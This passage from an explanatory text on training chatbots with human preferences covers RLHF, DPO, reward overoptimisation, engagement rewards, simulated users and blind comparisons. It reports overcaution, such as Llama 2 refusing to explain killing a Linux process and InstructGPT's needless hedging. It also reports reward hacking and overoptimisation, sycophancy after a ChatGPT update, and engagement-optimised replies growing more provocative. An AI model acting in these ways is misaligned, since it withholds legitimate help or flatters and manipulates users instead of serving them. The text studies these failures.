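For each reward-model prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine replies, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, learning the particular examples instead of the general pattern. Putting all the pairs from one prompt in a single training step solved this. The team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for every version, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

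Contractors preferred the replies of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Contractors who had produced none of the training data chose InstructGPT about as often. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

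People preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's, and the replies were also more truthful in some respects. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the reply should come from the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful, informative answers about twice as often on a benchmark of common misconceptions, although the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

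The team also compared preference training with accuracy training. They trained two versions of GPT-3, each on a large public collection of language tasks that are mostly easy to mark, such as classifying texts and answering questions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models in 78% and 79% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

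However, reinforcement learning made the model worse on several benchmarks. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. The table gives results for the largest models, each prompted with a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
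| French to English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

A version trained by imitation alone scored 65.90 on SQuADv2 and 35.85 on DROP, which suggests reinforcement learning caused most of the drop in scores on these two tests.

The last column shows the remedy. During reinforcement learning, the team kept training the model to predict text from GPT-3's original training data, by adding a term to the objective:

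$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" mixed pretraining examples into the preference training, using eight for every reply scored and a weight of $\gamma = 27.8$ on the pretraining loss. This doubled the training time. Contractors liked the replies about as much as before. Scores on SQuADv2 recovered fully and those on HellaSwag ended above their starting point, but scores on DROP and translation recovered only in part.

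Strengthening the penalty did not solve the problem. When the team raised $\beta$ from 0.02 to 2 on the smallest model, the reading scores still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty only restrains the model on the prompts it trains on, and few customers were asking benchmark questions. Pretraining text is far more varied.

InstructGPT also hedged too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. The reward model may have learned to score cautious wording highly even when there is little uncertainty.

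### Learning from comparisons without a separate reward model

RLHF is awkward to run, because the developer has to train several models and generate new replies throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), by working backwards from the formula for $\pi^*$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model that would be best for it:

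$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can calculate for real language. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same message. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both replies, it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

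$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the reply the person chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. $s(y)$ is positive if the model is now more likely to give the reply than the reference model is, and negative if it is less likely. Minimising the loss makes the chosen reply more likely, relative to the reference model, and the rejected one less likely. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have the strongest effect. The researchers found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

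In the example about Sam, DPO reaches the same answer as before. With $\beta = 0.5$ and raters split 75 to 25, the loss is lowest when the pleasing reply has a probability of 86%. DPO therefore does not protect the minority's preferences or the accuracy of the reply.

DPO does not need a separate reward model, reinforcement learning, or new replies generated during training. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat the older method at summarising and at writing single replies in dialogue.

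In its basic form, DPO uses no feedback on the new replies the model produces during training. Reinforcement learning scores those replies, so a bad habit that appears halfway through training can lose points if the reward model gives it a low score. DPO keeps using the same pairs of replies, which an earlier model wrote. Its loss also depends only on the gap between the two replies in a pair, so training can reduce the loss by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The probability then goes to other replies that no one has judged. A developer can add a fact check's score to a reward model's score, but to use the check with DPO, they must first turn its results into pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

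### When a higher score stops meaning a better reply

A reward model is an imperfect substitute for human raters, and training favours the replies it scores highly, including those it scores too highly. The reward model might correctly learn that raters like a sentence of sympathy about Sam, but then give an even higher score to a reply with five. Past some point, further training raises the score but makes the replies worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

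To measure overoptimisation, Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold reward.

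They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$, leaves the language model unchanged, has it write $n$ replies, and keeps the one with the highest score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a' - b'\log d)$$

where the constants depend on the reward model. The first factor makes the gold reward rise at the start, and the second eventually pulls it down. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The researchers worked out this formula from values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

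Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more.

Random error in the reward model explains only part of this. Suppose that a reply's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, true quality then rises by half as much as the score. For quality to fall as the score rises, the noise must behave differently, or the reward model must make systematic mistakes about the unusual replies that training produces.

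In these experiments, the penalty kept the model from moving as far, but it did not improve the gold reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues compare it to stopping training early, and warn that the result may depend on their settings. This fits the InstructGPT results, where contractors rated replies highest with $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02, and lower with no penalty or a very strong one. A penalty can keep a model near the distance where quality peaks, but developers still have to find that distance.

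Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of data. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain over the reference model grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, straying further from the reference model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the limit, but very slowly. Leaving constants aside, doubling the achievable gain means raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

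The team tested the data part of the formula by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak gains closely ($R^2$ between 0.97 and 0.99 with noise-free labels). It fitted clearly better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, though for the smallest reward model plain $\log M$ did about equally well. Both this study and the earlier one used a model in place of people, so neither shows how far a developer should train on real human judgements.

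DPO drops the reward model but is still prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge, followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for the length of replies did not prevent the decline in win rates and may even have made it worse.

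### Judging replies by written principles

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers also have language models judge replies against written principles. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional AI and has used it for its Claude models since 2023. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the principles to critique and revise its own replies during training, so the company doesn't rely solely on human feedback.

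A model's preference judgements can be used for training in the same way as human ones. In one test prompt from *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a model receives Anthropic's whole constitution, a user's message and several replies. It explains in two or three sentences which reply best follows the principles, then gives that reply's number. A developer could fit a reward model to thousands of such choices, or use them for DPO.

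In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains its reasons. Claude uses this document to write training material for later models, including example conversations, replies in line with the principles, and rankings of possible replies. Anthropic has also experimented with training a base model on generated stories and documents, some of them about who Claude is, before training it on chat transcripts.

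In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) explain that by helpfulness they do not mean "pleasing the user". They also give a reason for preferring judgement to fixed rules. If Claude were trained to recommend professional help whenever emotions came up, even when that did not serve the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. They present this as a risk, based on their current understanding of how narrow training spreads, not as a measured result.

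When a model judges replies against a company's written principles, the winning reply depends on those principles and how the model interprets them. "Sam is jealous" no longer wins just because 75% of raters prefer it. If the judging model is biased towards flattery or long answers, it can pass that bias on to the model being trained, with no human rater to object.

### How laboratories now combine several kinds of feedback

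Recent documents from AI laboratories describe a mixture of human judgements, written principles and automatic checks. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it first trains a model on ideal replies written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning with many reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. OpenAI says the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's final behaviour.

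The example about Sam shows that a fact check can have little effect if it is given too little weight. Suppose the developer keeps $\beta$ at 0.25 and adds a fact check that gives the correct reply a bonus. With a bonus of 0.5, the best possible model still gives the pleasing, wrong reply 88% of the time. This falls to about 50% with a bonus of 1 and about 2% with a bonus of 2.

An April 2025 update to ChatGPT added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (agreeing with, flattering or validating users beyond what the facts or their interests support).

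The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes training a large language model from China first on reasoning, then on tasks such as coding and searching, and finally on general conversation. In that last stage, the developers pursue "foundational correctness", "emotional intelligence" and quality on the specific task as separate objectives. They treat correctness as a precondition, because a polished reply with a factual error can still mislead.

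Developers score replies with three tools. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models that output a single number give steady scores and train efficiently, but the model being trained can more easily exploit them with superficial patterns. Language models that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more.

The developers also include replies by skilled human writers as models of style, because training only on machine-written replies tended to produce verbose, formulaic prose. As a final step, they train the finished model to imitate its own earlier versions on the tasks each had mastered, which recovers skills that later rounds had eroded. This addresses the same kind of loss as the pretraining text in InstructGPT. (When training for reasoning, where a judge can mark each answer right or wrong, they drop the KL penalty altogether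 to speed up learning.)

Language models often evaluate replies using a rubric, a list of criteria such as factual correctness and tone. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that rubrics extend this kind of training to tasks with no single correct answer, but make it depend heavily on the quality of the judge. People's choices can still influence the training indirectly. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses pairs of replies with known preferences to train one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to judge replies by it.

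Conflicts between aims remain. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *STAGE* that an update can make answers more helpful but less factually accurate or candid. They scored replies on 15 qualities, added these to training one at a time, and gave more weight to whichever the model was worst at at the time. A small model's average benchmark score rose from 32.8 to 44.8, about 5.5 points above the best alternative they tried. AI judges did the scoring, so it is unclear whether people would notice the improvement.

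An average also hides cases where the scores contradict each other. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses fixed rules to combine rubric scores, an overall score and checks by computer code, and acknowledges that these rules do not resolve severe disagreement. If a reply is the kindest of the set and also wrong, the formula still outputs a number, which reflects the developer's earlier decision about how much kindness should count.

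### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling* describes objective mismatch, a broader problem than over-optimisation that can appear even when no score has been pushed too far. A developer trains a reward model to predict choices, trains a language model to raise the reward, and evaluates the result with benchmarks or human ratings. Objective mismatch is the gap between these steps. No formula ties them together, yet developers commonly assume that if the reward is going up, the model is getting better.

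The InstructGPT team told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting training data. In the final evaluation, the team told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted the training choices would therefore have reflected different priorities from those used in the evaluation.

Reward models usually predict people's choices in new comparisons with no more than 60–75% accuracy, according to Lambert and Calandra. InstructGPT's reward model reached 72% for the contractors it had learned from and 70% for others. Pairs of contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so even the best possible predictor would match individual choices only between 73% of the time, if the disagreement was concentrated in some pairs of replies, and 84%, if it was spread evenly. But the reward models'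 accuracy figures describe typical pairs of replies, and a model trained to score highly may no longer write typical replies.

Lambert and Calandra list several familiar chatbot faults as signs of mismatch: long-windedness, hedging, repeated phrases and needless refusals. For example, Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. They attribute these faults to reward models overvaluing phrases that don't help the user, such as safety warnings, which the chatbot then learns to produce during training.

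For a social dialogue system, part of the mismatch comes from what the reward model scores. InstructGPT's training ended each episode after one reply, so a question such as whether anything had happened with Sam would be rewarded only for how well the question itself scored, even if it led to much better advice in the next reply.

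## Learning from whole conversations

Suppose the user who asks about Sam argued with Sam the day before the silence began, but doesn't mention it. The assistant can give the warm reply at once, or first ask whether anything happened. The table gives invented scores for each turn in both conversations. Each score is what the user gains from the turn minus the trouble it causes them, so a turn that only wastes time has a negative score.

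| Turn | Full answer first | Score | Question first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives general advice | 4 | Asks whether anything happened | 1 |
| 2 | Learns of the row, apologises, repeats the advice | −2 | Drafts a message that mentions the row | 5 |
| 3 | Suggests a cheerful message, which the user rejects | −2 | | |
| 4 | Asks what the row was about | −1 | | |
| 5 | Drafts a message that mentions the row | 5 | | |
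| Total | | 4 | | 6 |

A rater who compares only the first replies will choose the full answer over the clarifying question, by 4 points to 1. Over the whole conversation, asking the question first scores higher, by 6 points to 4, and takes three fewer turns. A model trained only on first replies would therefore learn not to ask clarifying questions.

The question isn't always worth asking. If nothing happened with Sam, the full answer settles the matter and scores 4 points, while asking first only delays the same advice and scores perhaps 3. If a share $p$ of users have left out something important, asking first averages $6p + 3(1-p) = 3 + 3p$ points, and answering first averages 4. Asking first is therefore better on average only if more than a third of users have left out something important.

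Adding up scores can also favor the worse conversation if a developer counts every extra message as a success. If each of the three wasted turns had earned 1 point instead of losing points, the longer conversation would have won by 12 to 6.

### Rewards from users' reactions

Reinforcement learning can take later turns into account by valuing a reply at

$$Q = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

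where $r_1$ is the reward for the reply itself, $r_2$ is the reward for the next one, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. With $\gamma = 0$ the full answer about Sam wins. The question overtakes it once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.4.

Finding a reward for every turn is difficult because few users will rate each reply. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) calculated rewards from implicit signals instead. They put over 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. They scored the replies on signs that the user was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, the number of times the user typed "ha", and how long the user kept talking. They also rewarded asking questions and similarity in meaning between the user's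 and the chatbot's messages. In a follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) used 46,061 pairs, or 45,179 after filtering out profanity and invalid messages.

The training was offline, using only stored conversations. This let the researchers check a model before anyone talked to it, but it made learning harder. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that overrates a strange reply will try it and get a poor reward. Offline, nobody responds to the strange reply, so the error remains and training keeps favouring that reply.

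The team used two safeguards. They penalized the model for straying from the pretrained language model, as RLHF does. They also estimated a reply's future value several times, each time with random parts of the network switched off, and used the lowest estimate. Without the penalty, a model learned to ask a question every turn and to use the maximum number of words, much of it nonsense such as "where did you say to me?".

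Paid workers then talked to the chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total of 5 to 35. In 2019, 90 workers gave 718 ratings, and the best version with the penalty averaged 14.7, compared with 11.9 for standard offline learning. In 2020, 80 workers gave 600 ratings. The best version with the penalty averaged 12.2 and the standard method 8.7, but the language model with no reinforcement learning averaged 16.0.

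The trained chatbots drew more laughter and positive sentiment from users than that language model did, but people did not rate them higher. Jaques and colleagues point to repetition as a likely reason. With so little data, the models may have settled on a narrow range of remarks that users had liked before.

To find out which signals helped, the researchers also trained chatbots on one signal at a time. The table shows their total ratings.

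| Signal rewarded | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment from the user | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Laughter from the user | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Similarity in meaning | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Asking questions | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Users' upvotes and downvotes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| Longer conversations | 13.57 | Not tested |
| Avoiding repetition | Not tested | 15.48 |

The margins of error are around two points either way, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The chatbot trained on positive sentiment came first in 2019, and the one trained to avoid repetition came first in 2020. In 2020 the chatbot trained on votes did about as well as the one trained on sentiment, although Jaques and colleagues argue that votes are too rare to learn from and that implicit signals work better. Before training, they checked candidate signals against the votes and found that upvoted replies did not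 score higher for conversation length.

### Keeping people talking

With more data, the choice of signal made a clearer difference. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had put online. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would produce it. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies and the classifier picked one, so the chatbot stayed the same. Crowd workers compared the chosen replies with ordinary ones, and GPT-3.5 labelled controversial and unfriendly replies. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

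| Signal | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user's reply is positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| The user's reply is joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The last two signals also required at least five words. Choosing replies that would keep the user talking produced the most controversial messages, possibly because a provoked user is likely to reply. Choosing replies that would bring joy halved the share of controversial messages. The signal with the largest lead also produced more unfriendly replies than usual, which a developer who looked only at people's choices would have missed.

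Training a chatbot to elicit joyful replies also has a drawback. Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversy may prevent serious discussion, for example of injustice or everyday misfortune. Someone lying awake over Sam's silence is unlikely to sound joyful even after an excellent reply, so the chatbot might learn to change the subject.

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), its researchers Irvine, Boubert and colleagues aimed to keep people using the app. They trained three reward models on users' behaviour and used each one to pick the best of several candidate replies. They gave separate groups of new users different versions of the chatbot and followed the users for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to a chatbot without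 a reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users had returned before, a rise of 30.3% would bring the figure to about 13%. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which the forward-looking self decides whether to come back, so a return visit is better evidence that a user likes the chatbot than a long conversation is.

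Frequent use of a chatbot app is still poor evidence that it benefits people. A person might return every day because the app is fun, or because it has taken the place of friends. Irvine and colleagues treat engagement and entertainment as the critical property of a social chatbot, and they did not measure whether users were better off. They could have measured this with the same comparison between groups, for instance by asking both groups after a month how lonely they felt or how often they had seen friends.

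### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Stored conversations show what happened after a chatbot's reply, but not what would have happened after a different reply. Researchers can't rerun the same conversation with a real user to test other replies, so they often use simulated users.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used GPT-4o-mini to play a person with a goal that the assistant has to discover. For each candidate reply, the simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation for a few turns, several times over. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

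$$\text{reward} = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{judge}} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{length},\, 1)\big]$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ measures how well the conversation achieved the goal, and $R_{\text{judge}}$ is an AI judge's rating of how engaging it was. The last term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, and $\lambda$ sets how large the penalty is. This term serves the same purpose as the negative scores in the example about Sam. The developer can use the rewards for reinforcement learning, or rank replies by them and train with DPO.

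One of their cases shows the same reversal. A user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. Reply A supplies code immediately, but the code also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user never requested. Reply B asks about such details first. An AI judge that saw only the immediate reply rated A more helpful. When the reward included two or three simulated turns, B scored much higher, because its questions led to correct code and A's assumptions didn't.

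The researchers then had 201 crowd workers write a document with an assistant's help over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people finished 10.4% faster with the trained model than with the original, Llama 3.1 8B. Simply instructing the original model to ask questions worked less well. People took longer, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

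The trained model also asked for clarification too often. In a separate test with clear and ambiguous questions, training raised the share of ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification from 16% to 53%, but it also raised the share of clear ones from 10% to 28%. Some of the extra requests would therefore have added an unnecessary turn for users.

A reward for a whole conversation doesn't show which turn deserves the credit. If the user ends up with a good message to Sam, the question five turns earlier may have mattered most. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with three language models that play a distressed person, a supporter and a judge. At each turn the supporter can try any of eight support strategies, so the conversation branches. The judge scores the replies for empathy, information, naturalness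 and how well the strategy works, and the last score counts double. The method looks up to three turns ahead, averages the scores there, and passes that average back to the earlier choices on the same branch.

Training then adjusts how often the model chooses each strategy. In the ideal case, the probability of strategy $a$ at point $s$ in the conversation is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\text{total reward of the endings that follow } a}{\text{total reward of all endings that follow } s}$$

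If asking about the row leads to endings worth 6 points and giving advice leads to endings worth 2, the model should ask 75% of the time. Training that maximises the reward would push this towards 100%, so the formula preserves some variety. (Because it adds up endings, it also favours a strategy with many moderately good endings over one with a single excellent one.)

Removing the turn-by-turn supervision lowered the score for matching human supporters' strategies from 63.6 to 47.5 out of 100. Human experts preferred the trained model to GPT-4o in 48.5% of comparisons, preferred GPT-4o in 16.3%, and rated the rest as ties. This is encouraging, but the distressed people in training were simulated, and an expert's preference doesn't show that a person in distress would feel better.

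### How far to trust a simulated user

Post-trained models are poor imitators of people. When they play users, they tend to be cooperative and well organised, while real users leave things out, change their minds and get annoyed. An assistant trained on conversations with these simulated users may therefore learn to handle users unlike the real ones.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. One simulator was an ordinary post-trained model instructed to act as a user. Another was further trained on real users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

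In the final test, 283 people worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants and chose one. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing model.

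On an automatic test, enlarging the simulator trained on real messages brought a significant gain, but using a larger role-playing model did not. Giving the role-player personalities, such as an impatient one, helped but did not close the gap. Realism helped most in creative writing and role play. It made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user.

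The failure was hard to see from the training scores. With its own role-playing partner, the first assistant scored 88.5 out of 100, compared with 88.7 for the assistant trained on the realistic simulator. When both were tested with the realistic simulator, the first scored 72.9 and the second scored 82.5. Testing an assistant with a simulator it has never met can therefore catch this problem inexpensively before real people are asked.

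These results seem to conflict with CollabLLM, which also used a role-playing model and still improved real people's ratings. The two studies used different assistants and rewards, and CollabLLM's reward penalized length, but it is unclear which difference mattered. At present, a simulated user is good enough to produce practice conversations, especially if it was trained on real messages. It can't replace a test with people, and even the better simulator brought only a modest gain. Both user studies involved writing tasks, so they provide little evidence about conversations with someone who is lonely or upset.

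A model can also learn directly from real conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, using the conversation so far, the assistant's reply and the user's next message. That next message often contains useful evidence, such as a repeated request or a correction. Scores rose on all four reported benchmarks, which included instruction-following and knowledge, even though the conversations were noisy and had no ratings. Those benchmarks don't measure whether the trained model holds better long conversations. The user's next message is also a reaction to one reply, so advice that pleases a user now but that they regret next week would still count as a success.

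### Timing in spoken conversation

A good spoken answer can fail because it comes at the wrong moment. Moshi, an openly available speech model, listens and talks at the same time, so it can interrupt people or leave them waiting. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) trained Moshi on preferences about timing as well as content.

The researchers let people talk to Moshi freely, transcribed the conversations with a timestamp for each word, and deleted the users' audio for privacy. An AI judge looked for faulty replies and wrote better ones, while a program helped detect timing errors. If Moshi had cut someone off, the preferred response began after the person had finished, often with the same wording. If Moshi had stayed silent, the preferred response was an answer. A synthetic voice then read the users' words, and the researchers trained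 Moshi on the pairs of faulty and preferred responses with a form of DPO. In the set where every pair came from a different point in a conversation, 57% of the 154,301 pairs involved only timing.

The balance between the two timing faults strongly affected how much Moshi talked. Training only on cases where Moshi had been too silent raised its accuracy on spoken questions from 36.1% to 39.4%, but it also raised the average number of words before a long pause from 21 to 89. The researchers used fewer of these cases in their final mix, which lowered the average to 51 and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

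Annotators then rated transcripts of people's conversations with both versions. In conversations of about 30 seconds, the trained version did better on coherence, engagement and relevance. At 90 and 120 seconds it was still more engaging, but the other results were mixed. Using transcripts may have hidden some of the difference in timing. The researchers attribute the mixed results to their training pairs, most of which corrected only the first faulty reply in a conversation, so Moshi had little training on what comes later.

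## Measuring whether people prefer the result

After training a new version of the assistant, a developer needs to know whether people prefer it to the old one. The developer can't rely on the reward model for this, because training has already favoured replies that it scores highly. The usual method is a blind comparison, in which people see both versions' replies to the same message, without knowing which is which, and choose the one they prefer.

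### Running a blind comparison

The messages should be real user messages that the developer did not use in training. A random sample of conversations gives the right overall mix but few examples of rare situations. If 2% of conversations involve someone in distress, a sample of 500 will contain about ten. The developer can collect extra comparisons for these situations and report them separately. Suppose the new version wins 56% of ordinary comparisons but only 30% of those involving distress. Its overall win rate is still 55.5%, so someone who saw only the total would miss the problem.

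Hiding the names matters because people have expectations about products they know. The developer should also put each version on the left half the time and remove replies in which the assistant names itself.

Judges need a way to say that they have no preference. Suppose 200 people each compare a reply from the old version with one from the new, and the new version wins 90 times, loses 70 and ties 40. It wins 56% of the decisive votes (90 of 160), or 55% of all votes if each tie counts as half a win (110 of 200). Either figure is fair as long as the developer says which it is and reports the ties. A large share of ties suggests that many users would not notice the change.

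For a share $p$ of $n$ decisive votes, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In the example, the margin of error is nearly 8 points, so the true share could be from 49% to 64%, and the old version may be just as good. Four times as many votes would halve the margin, so the same proportions among 800 people would give a range of 52% to 60%, which is a clear lead.

This formula assumes that the votes are independent, but one person's votes tend to resemble each other. If each person casts $m$ votes and those votes have a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ votes are equivalent to only about $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. If 50 people cast 20 votes each and the correlation is 0.1, their 1,000 votes are equivalent to about 345 independent ones.

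### Turning many comparisons into one rating

A win rate is enough for two versions. Fifty systems form 1,225 possible pairs, and many of those pairs will have met rarely or never. Leaderboards therefore use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit one rating per system to all the votes together. They usually report the ratings on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of $\Delta$ points corresponds to a win probability of

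$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

For a lead of 100 points, $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so the leader should win about 64% of decisive votes. The last column of the table shows the number of decisive votes needed for the margin of error to exclude 50%, if the observed share is exactly as predicted.

| Lead in points | Predicted share of decisive votes | Votes needed |
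|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 25 | 53.6% | about 740 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 180 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 45 |

Luck could push the observed share below the prediction, so a developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real lead needs about twice as many votes. The conversion also depends on how the leaderboard treats ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the 64% includes ties. With a quarter of votes tied, the leader would then be winning about 69% of the rest.

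Ratings also predict how people will vote between systems that have not been compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win 76% of decisive votes against C. This works only if people's preferences fit a single scale. Suppose a warm system beats a brisk one, the brisk one beats a system that asks questions, and that system beats the warm one, each by 60 to 40. All three then get the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts an even split for every pair.

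### Chatbot Arena

The best-known public comparison is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how visitors write their own messages and vote for one of two anonymous replies. They can also call it a tie, mark both as bad or keep chatting before deciding. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and a filter removes conversations that name a model or company.

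By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, or roughly 8,000 votes per model. The researchers sampled pairs more often when another vote would most reduce the uncertainty, then weighted the votes to correct for this uneven sampling. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, meaning that the low end of their score range is above the high end of its own.

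The conversations averaged only 1.3 turns, so the ratings mostly reflect first replies. This is a serious limitation for a social dialogue system, because the benefit of a question like the one about Sam often appears only in later turns.

By November 2026 the leading models were very close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report on the leaderboard, gives these scores for 16–22 November:

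| Rank | Model | Score and margin | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
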